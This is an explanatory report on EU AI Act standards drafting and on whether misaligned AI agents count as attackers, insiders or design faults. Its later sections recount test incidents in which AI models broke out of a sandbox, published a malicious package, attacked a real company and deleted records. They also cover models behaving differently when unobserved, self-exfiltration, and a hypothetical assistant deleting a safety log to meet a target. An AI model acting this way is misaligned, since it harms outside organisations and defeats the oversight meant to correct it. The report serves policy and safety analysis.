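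prEN 18228 defines misuse broadly. It repeats the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers uses that can result from human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". A note adds that misuse can be intentional. For example, an employer who used the hiring software to decide whom to dismiss would be misusing it intentionally. Unlike ISO's draft for machines, the definition does not exclude illegal acts.

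Misuse by another AI system could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose an employer's website shows applicants how well their CVs match a job, and an applicant asks an AI assistant to improve the score. The assistant tries hundreds of versions and finds that adding an invented certificate raises the score. The applicant may never read the final version closely. A developer using prEN 18228 could treat this as foreseeable misuse and limit the number of tries, even though it would be hard to call it an attempt by a malicious third party.

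### Which draft covers robustness

If the wrong grades came from a software fault, the developer would need the robustness standard, which is hard to identify. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an appeal for experts, describes a "trustworthiness framework" that would cover five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. CEN numbered this framework prEN 18229 and divided it into parts, but the part numbers differ between published lists.

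In the May 2025 project entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. A later DIN entry keeps that title but has an abstract about transparency. The draft of prEN 18228 refers to Part 1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". However, the July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, gives logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, and includes no part on robustness.

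Two projects began on 4 August 2026, which DIN lists as Part 4 of prEN 18229, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The committee has apparently split two documents into five. Some catalogues still show the old titles, so a company that orders Part 2 because of its old title may receive a document on transparency.

The cybersecurity draft went out for comment before the separate robustness project began, so commenters could not compare it with a finished robustness text. Industrial plants and cars had safety standards long before they had security standards, but under the AI Act the standard for attacks is much further along than the standard for errors.

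The drafters working on robustness will have to decide which disturbances a system must withstand, because no system can withstand them all. If they include wrong grades, whether accidental or deliberate, the developer can start investigating at once. If they include only accidental errors, the developer will face the same difficulty as one who uses NIST's taxonomy and finds mislabelled pictures.

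### The false grades under the whole set

Once the standards are complete, the developer of the hiring software would have to use several of them for the same 400 CVs. The quality management standard, EN 18286, covers how a company governs, controls and documents its AI work, which could include how it chooses and supervises contractors. Another draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets, and a check for inconsistent grades under it might catch the certificate before anyone suspects an attack.

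The cybersecurity draft covers finding the attacker's trick and repairing the model. The logging draft could help the developer identify which applicants benefited, if the logs record what raised each ranking. The human oversight draft matters because a recruiter may notice that several applicants hold a certificate nobody has heard of. But a recruiter who sees only the top 50 names cannot tell who is missing, so oversight is better at finding applicants who got interviews they didn't deserve than those who lost interviews as a result.

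The developer would bring these results together under prEN 18228 and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The robustness standard should cover what happens next if the false grades have already started a feedback loop. By early December 2026, the documents had reached these stages:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July, cited on 14 October |
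| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for comment on 7 May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for comment on 28 May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August |

### Late standards and postponed duties

EN 18286 was the first of these standards to be finished. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Following it now lets a developer claim the presumption for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, but not for the requirements of Article 15.

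The European Commission had also considered whether the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would satisfy Article 17. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it rejected the standard because of fundamental differences in how risk is understood and in the purpose of the management system. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not give the hiring developer a presumption of conformity with Article 17 either.

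The other drafts are well behind schedule. DIN and the other national bodies received prEN 18282 more than eight months late, and DIN's Lithuanian counterpart accepted comments until 14 July. The logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out more than 15 months late. The German consultation on human oversight followed in August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the one on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) began on 11 September. The public entries for these consultations give dates but no results.

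These delays helped push back the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk AI. Recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. The duties for hiring software and other high-risk uses listed in the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

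The hiring developer therefore has about a year left. If the robustness standard is not ready by then, the developer will still have to meet Article 15(4) and show that it does so without a harmonised standard. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the robustness project began, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it again.

The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications in place of the standards. It said it could publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would help developers choose tests but would not give them the presumption of conformity.

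### Complaints that the drafts are vague

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. The current drafts are more than a year newer and may have fixed some of this, but coherence was a known problem before the committee split the trustworthiness framework into five parts.

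The Commission will use a checklist for its final review, which requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible. A test that lets each developer decide what the attacker is assumed to know could fail both requirements. Under the checklist, requirements should also apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources, but prEN 18228 has a clause headed "Competence of personnel". The Commission may accept that clause because Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process, which people have to carry out.

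Some of the vagueness is justified, because these standards have to cover hiring software, exam grading and power grids, and no single error limit would suit them all. The Commission's request allows more specific rules for particular sectors. The Commission also expects the general standards to offer a range of technical solutions, with guidance on choosing among them where possible. For attacks, the drafters could require every developer to use the same test method, such as testing against an attacker who knows the training data, and let the acceptable failure rate depend on the use.

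### Complaints about the speed of drafting

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a statement from CEN-CENELEC, describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a standard had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would start work on the next version immediately after publication and deal with the comments there.

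A correction could then arrive too late for the first edition. A security researcher might point out during the consultation that a poisoning test would miss the invented certificate. If enough national bodies approved the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the weak test and correct it later. Meanwhile, if the Commission had cited the standard, developers might use that test to claim the presumption of conformity.

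CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that the working groups see each draft before the consultation, and that the consultation remains open to national members and stakeholders. Delaying a standard would also leave developers without an agreed test for poisoning for longer. Publishing early is reasonable for clauses on documentation, where a mistake mostly causes extra paperwork. For attack tests, it would be safer to correct serious errors before publication, even if that takes a few more months.

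### Complaints about closed drafting

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. According to the letter opening the inquiry, the group objected that the public could not see who sat on JTC 21, whose interests they represented or what the minutes contained, and argued that big technology companies dominated the work.

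The Commission replied in February 2026 that the committee needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This partly answers the complaint, but a headcount does not show who writes the text or who has time to attend every meeting. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

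The Commission also defended keeping the working papers closed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only after it has cited a standard, and that releasing earlier papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It adds that anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation.

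A decision on 25 November 2026 found no maladministration, according to the case page for the reply by the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Openness matters particularly for the cybersecurity standard because its drafters help decide which attackers developers must prepare for. When GAO examined the American design basis threat for nuclear plants, it could compare successive drafts and see why staff had changed them. If JTC 21 weakened the assumption about an attacker's knowledge, the public could compare the consultation draft with the final standard but could not read the minutes that might explain the change.

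## Whether standards treat a misaligned AI system as an adversary

The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act describes attackers as third parties, so it is unclear how it would classify an AI system that causes harm with no third party involved. A misaligned system pursues aims or uses methods that its developer and operator did not intend, even though no outsider has interfered with it. It resembles a faulty product because its behaviour comes from how people designed and trained it, but it can also resemble an attacker because it may try one method after another until something works. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests, which gave regulators and standards bodies actual cases to classify.

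### Tests that reached real organisations

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four such incidents. Each model was doing a standard exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. However, a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open. As is usual in these exercises, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

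- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped after concluding that they were real.
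- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it changed its mind, and it now sees two kinds of misalignment. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and the other is "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and it has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

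The misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

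### The case for calling it a design mistake

The incidents fit much of the definition of a systematic failure. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. But when the company built a misconfigured exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and tasks. It still suggests that break-ins were rare partly because the situation that triggers them was rare, just as a covered gas detector fails only when gas leaks.

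This classification also keeps responsibility with the developer, who chose the training data, the rewards and the tests. If a company could call its own product an attacker, it might present itself as the victim. Changes to training also seem to help, since Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

Engineers remove a systematic failure by finding the mistake and correcting it, but when Anthropic looked for the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it could not identify a single one. Behaviour also varied from run to run. The research model stopped its attack in the original incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns that the company started from points in that incident. Engineers will struggle to show that they have removed a mistake if they cannot locate it and see its effects only some of the time.

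### The case for calling it an insider

An AI agent at work has passwords and permissions that get it past the barriers to outsiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares misaligned behaviour in research settings with existing categories of insider risk. It counts blackmail by a model as a potential leak, and sabotage as a possible intentional cyber threat or, "at best", an unintentional one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group on AI risk, classes an agent with authorised access and misaligned objectives as a kind of insider. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, argues that conventional cybersecurity is needed to stop outside attacks on AI but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders.

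The best reason for this classification is that an agent can search for a way past a barrier. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to reach a protected file, and somebody has left one open by mistake. A software bug that sends one command down a random route will get through 1 time in 1,000, but an agent that tries 500 different routes will get through half the time. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is long enough for many attempts. The rate of accidental breaches is therefore a poor predictor of how well a barrier will hold against an agent.

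An operator who accepts the comparison with disloyal employees would use the measures that nuclear plants use against them, such as limited permissions and separation of duties, with some changes for AI. If an agent proposes a harmful step in 1% of its tasks and a human reviewer misses one in five of those steps, harmful steps get through in 0.2% of tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model, it may accept the reasoning that produced the step, and the rate could stay close to 1%. The two copies would share a common cause of failure, like redundant channels with the same design mistake.

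### Whether an adversary needs intentions

Many people object that calling software an adversary attributes hostility to it without evidence. Existing definitions support this objection: ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard, defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation, and the FAA's definition of an electronic attack covers only human action. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an article by Ayres and Balkin whose title describes AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". In the Claude incidents, the models were still trying to solve the exercise they were given.

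A threat model can leave out intentions. To protect a file from an agent, engineers need to know what the agent can reach, what it can do there and how it has behaved in similar situations. Guards at a nuclear plant also prepare for attackers' numbers and weapons without needing to know why they are attacking. When NIST announced an inquiry into agent security, it warned of models that "harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs", describing an effect without making any claim about motives.

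Leaving intentions out also avoids relying on unreliable evidence. Anthropic regrets making strong claims in July about what its models believed, based only on what the models had written. Anyone trying to prove hostile intent from such text would face the same problem.

An operator can design protective barriers as if the agent were an adversary, but this does not settle who is to blame. A regulator can still ask what the developer did wrong.

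### The case for a category of its own

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists "uncompromised models" as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity, separate from attacks and planted backdoors. Its examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives or engage in "specification gaming", which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. Computer security usually aims to protect these three properties, so the request treats misalignment as a security problem even when nobody is attacking.

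A separate category makes sense because neither of the older approaches, safety engineering and insider controls, is sufficient alone. Safety engineers look for the mistake but do not normally assume that anything will search for gaps in their barriers. Insider controls limit the damage but do not correct the faulty training. For a misaligned agent, the developer should look for the cause, and the operator should limit access on the assumption that the developer will not find it.

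A new category for misaligned AI could also lead safety and security committees to each leave the problem to the other, as has happened with the factory employee who rewires an interlock to injure a colleague. It would be safer to require both safety and security treatments in the existing standards than to wait for a third set of documents.

### Whether good behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

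If misalignment is a design mistake, tests sample the situations the system will meet. As with the test drives for false braking, if an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without deleting a file it should keep, we can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, provided the real tasks resemble the tested ones.

If the agent is more like an insider who hides misconduct when watched, even a perfect sample of tasks may mislead. For example, an agent might delete such files in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when there are signs of a test. Recognisable tests would not reveal the problem, whether there were 3,000 or 3 million of them. With 300 tests that the agent could not tell from ordinary work, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

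The Claude incidents show the opposite difference, because the models described a real environment as simulated and caused harm there. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of comparable tests, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this means for real systems, where the newer models might hold back or might mistake a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

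Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one, but says that building alignment tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

Operators can rely less on such predictions by testing the barriers as well as the model. They could give skilled testers the agent's permissions and ask them to reach the protected file by any means. A barrier that withstands this test offers some protection even if the agent misbehaves, though the agent may find a route that the testers missed.

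### One deleted log and four possible causes

In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant reads suppliers' manuals and updates settings in a factory. A safety log on a packaging machine records every time the guard opens and the machine fails to stop, and it shows three such events in a week. The assistant deletes the log on Friday. On Monday, an inspector finds no recorded events and passes the faulty interlock.

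The deletion could have come about in several ways:

- **Software bug.** A clean-up tool reads 03/12 as 12 March instead of 3 December and treats the log as nearly nine months old.
- **Injected instruction.** A supplier's manual contains hidden text that tells the assistant to clear the log.
- **Poisoned training data.** Somebody has planted examples that teach the model to delete logs from this make of machine.
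- **Shortcut.** The assistant's task is to bring the number of open safety warnings to zero by the end of the shift. The factory's software counts warnings from the log, so deleting it is quicker than getting the switch replaced.

| Cause | Kind of event | Documents that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Systematic failure | IEC 61508 if the software is part of a safety function; ETSI's EN 304 223 on withstanding system failure |
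| Injected instruction | Attack | NIST AI 100-2, ISO/IEC 27090 and EN 304 223 |
| Poisoned training data | Attack | NIST AI 100-2, ISO/IEC 27090 and EN 304 223 |
| Shortcut | Misaligned system | None specifically |

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), written to inform the ETSI standard, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The shortcut is harder to classify. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes reward hacking, which is similar, but the report gives guidance on AI in functional safety, and this assistant performs no safety function. A developer could interpret ETSI's phrase "AI system failure" broadly enough to include the shortcut. But the assistant reached the number it was asked for and no component broke down, so another developer could reasonably disagree.

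Some requirements help even if nobody classifies the cause. Under ETSI's rule on limited permissions, an assistant could be allowed to add log entries but not delete them. It would then be much less likely to lose the log for any of these reasons, although it might still reduce the count another way, such as by disconnecting the sensor. The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires protection against corruption, which may cover the log as data that matter for safety. However, that duty falls on the machine's manufacturer, who may not know about the assistant.

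The factory still has to find the cause, because different causes need different repairs. It could use Anthropic's method from the Claude incidents and re-run the model from a chosen point with one thing changed. Suppose the assistant deletes the log in 40 of 100 reruns. It does so in 41 when the engineers remove the manual, and in 39 when they correct the date tool. When they count warnings from a separate copy, so that deleting the log no longer lowers the count, deletions fall to 2, which suggests the assistant was deleting the log as a shortcut to a lower count. If the assistant had kept deleting logs from this one make of machine, the engineers would have reason to suspect the training data.

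### Whether "model flaws" covers the shortcut

Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists "model flaws" without defining them. Poisoning and evasion are listed separately, so the term presumably covers something else. In ordinary language, a model that destroys safety records to meet a target has a flaw. On this reading, the developer of a high-risk system would have to address that behavior as it would address poisoning.

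A narrower reading, in which a flaw matters only if somebody could exploit it, fits the paragraph better. The rest of the paragraph concerns cybersecurity, requires resistance to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, and presents the list as ways of dealing with vulnerabilities specific to AI. The shortcut may still qualify under this reading, because anyone who can set the assistant's targets could get it to delete the log without mentioning the log. A developer who wants to be safe should therefore record the tendency as a vulnerability.

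Article 15(4), on errors and faults, may seem a better fit for behaviour that involves no attacker. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly, though robustness fits best. The deleted log illustrates the problem, because the assistant's report of zero warnings was accurate and would also be consistent if the assistant did the same every week.

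Both paragraphs apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The committee drafting prEN 18282 could state, under the standard's headings on model flaws, whether a flaw must involve an attacker to count.

### The model as an insider in the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts, explains how. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to treating a model as an adversary than any of the standards do.

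Developers who sign the code must always consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the code, loss of control may arise from misalignment, deception or resistance to changes in a model's goals, none of which requires an outside attacker.

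Samwald and colleagues sort the sources of risk much like a threat model. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as evading human oversight or recognising that it is being evaluated. Propensities are its tendencies, including misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI systems. Affordances include the tools and computing power it can use. For the factory assistant, these would be its ability to manage files, its tendency to take shortcuts and its permission to delete the log. The code puts terms such as "power-seeking" in quotation marks, perhaps because its drafters also had doubts about attributing motives to AI systems.

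The code counts AI models among the insiders that developers must protect against. Its glossary defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and also includes accidental leaks. Its security appendix (Appendix 4.4) requires developers to protect against insiders, "including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, out of secure storage.

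The measures in the appendix cover less than the definition does. Developers must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to guard against self-exfiltration. They must also check training data for signs of tampering to guard against sabotage of training and use. The data check could catch a person who poisoned the data, but not a model that sabotages something because of its ordinary training.

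The code also describes outside attackers much more precisely than it describes a model acting as an insider. The outside attackers are comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, major existing infrastructure and no prior access. Testers can measure a defence against this description, as they can with a nuclear plant's design basis threat. The code sets no similar level of skill, time or access for the model.

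These security duties protect the developer's models from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so they would not apply to an assistant that deletes a customer's log. A model is also exempt if a more capable one is already free to download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since few people would steal a model when they can get a better one for free. It makes less sense for sabotage, because a weaker model inside a developer's network can still do damage there.

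Samwald and colleagues ask for test results that represent how a model behaves outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, and they must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. The unsolved problem in the Claude incidents was how to meet this demand. The code also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but allows a rating such as "moderate".

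### A voluntary code and the planned investigations

Codes of practice and harmonised standards are both voluntary, but according to the European Commission only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. By the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The standards now in preparation for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, so a developer of general-purpose models has no harmonised standard to follow.

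The first enforcement cases may show how much the topics the code covers matter in practice. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, and whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

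According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing, so the companies may have a defence that does not depend on how the models are classified. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that view, the Commission would judge the developer's precautions, as an inspector would after a design mistake, even if the precaution at issue was a barrier against the model.

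### Work on agents at NIST and the ITU

At least two standards bodies are doing work that identifies the AI system itself as a source of danger. NIST's January 2026 request for information includes a category for uncompromised models, but it sets no requirements. In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting.

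Most respondents did not want NIST to write a separate set of rules. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and many others asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks, including its catalogue of security controls. Extending them would be quicker than starting again, but NIST would need to revisit the assumptions behind each control. For example, a rule that two authorised users must approve a change would have to state that two copies of one model do not count as two users.

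The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a larger programme. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its security group had 25 projects on agents by June 2026, 17 of them new that month. Many concern agents' identities, agents' permissions or attacks on agents. One, called XSTR.magAI-behavior, addresses "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" and the controls that could manage them. It draws on developers' published reports on their most advanced models.

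That project is due to produce only a technical report. A planned ITU recommendation would set technical requirements for the security of autonomous agents, but ITU's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* lists it as under study and due in the last quarter of 2028. In July 2026 the group told the ISO/IEC committees for AI and information security about its programme, according to ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). Those committees maintain the standards that cover the injected instruction and the poisoned data, so they could add coverage of the shortcut to documents companies already use.
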